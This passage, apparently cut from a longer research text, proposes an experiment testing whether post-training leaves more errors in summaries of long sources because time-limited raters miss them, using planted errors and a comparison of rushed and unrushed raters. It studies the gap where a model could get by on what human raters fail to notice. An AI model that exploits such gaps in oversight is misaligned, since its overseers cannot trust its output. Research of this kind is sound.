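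A direct test would compare summaries of the same length from a base model and its post-trained version, on sources of several lengths. Researchers would also plant errors in some of the summaries and measure how many the raters noticed at each source length, under the time limits used in training. If training removes fewer errors on long sources because raters miss them, the share it removes should fall as raters notice fewer of the planted errors. To separate this from the model's difficulty with long documents, researchers could train two copies of the model on the same long sources, one with ratings from people given three minutes per summary and the other with ratings from people given as long as they needed.
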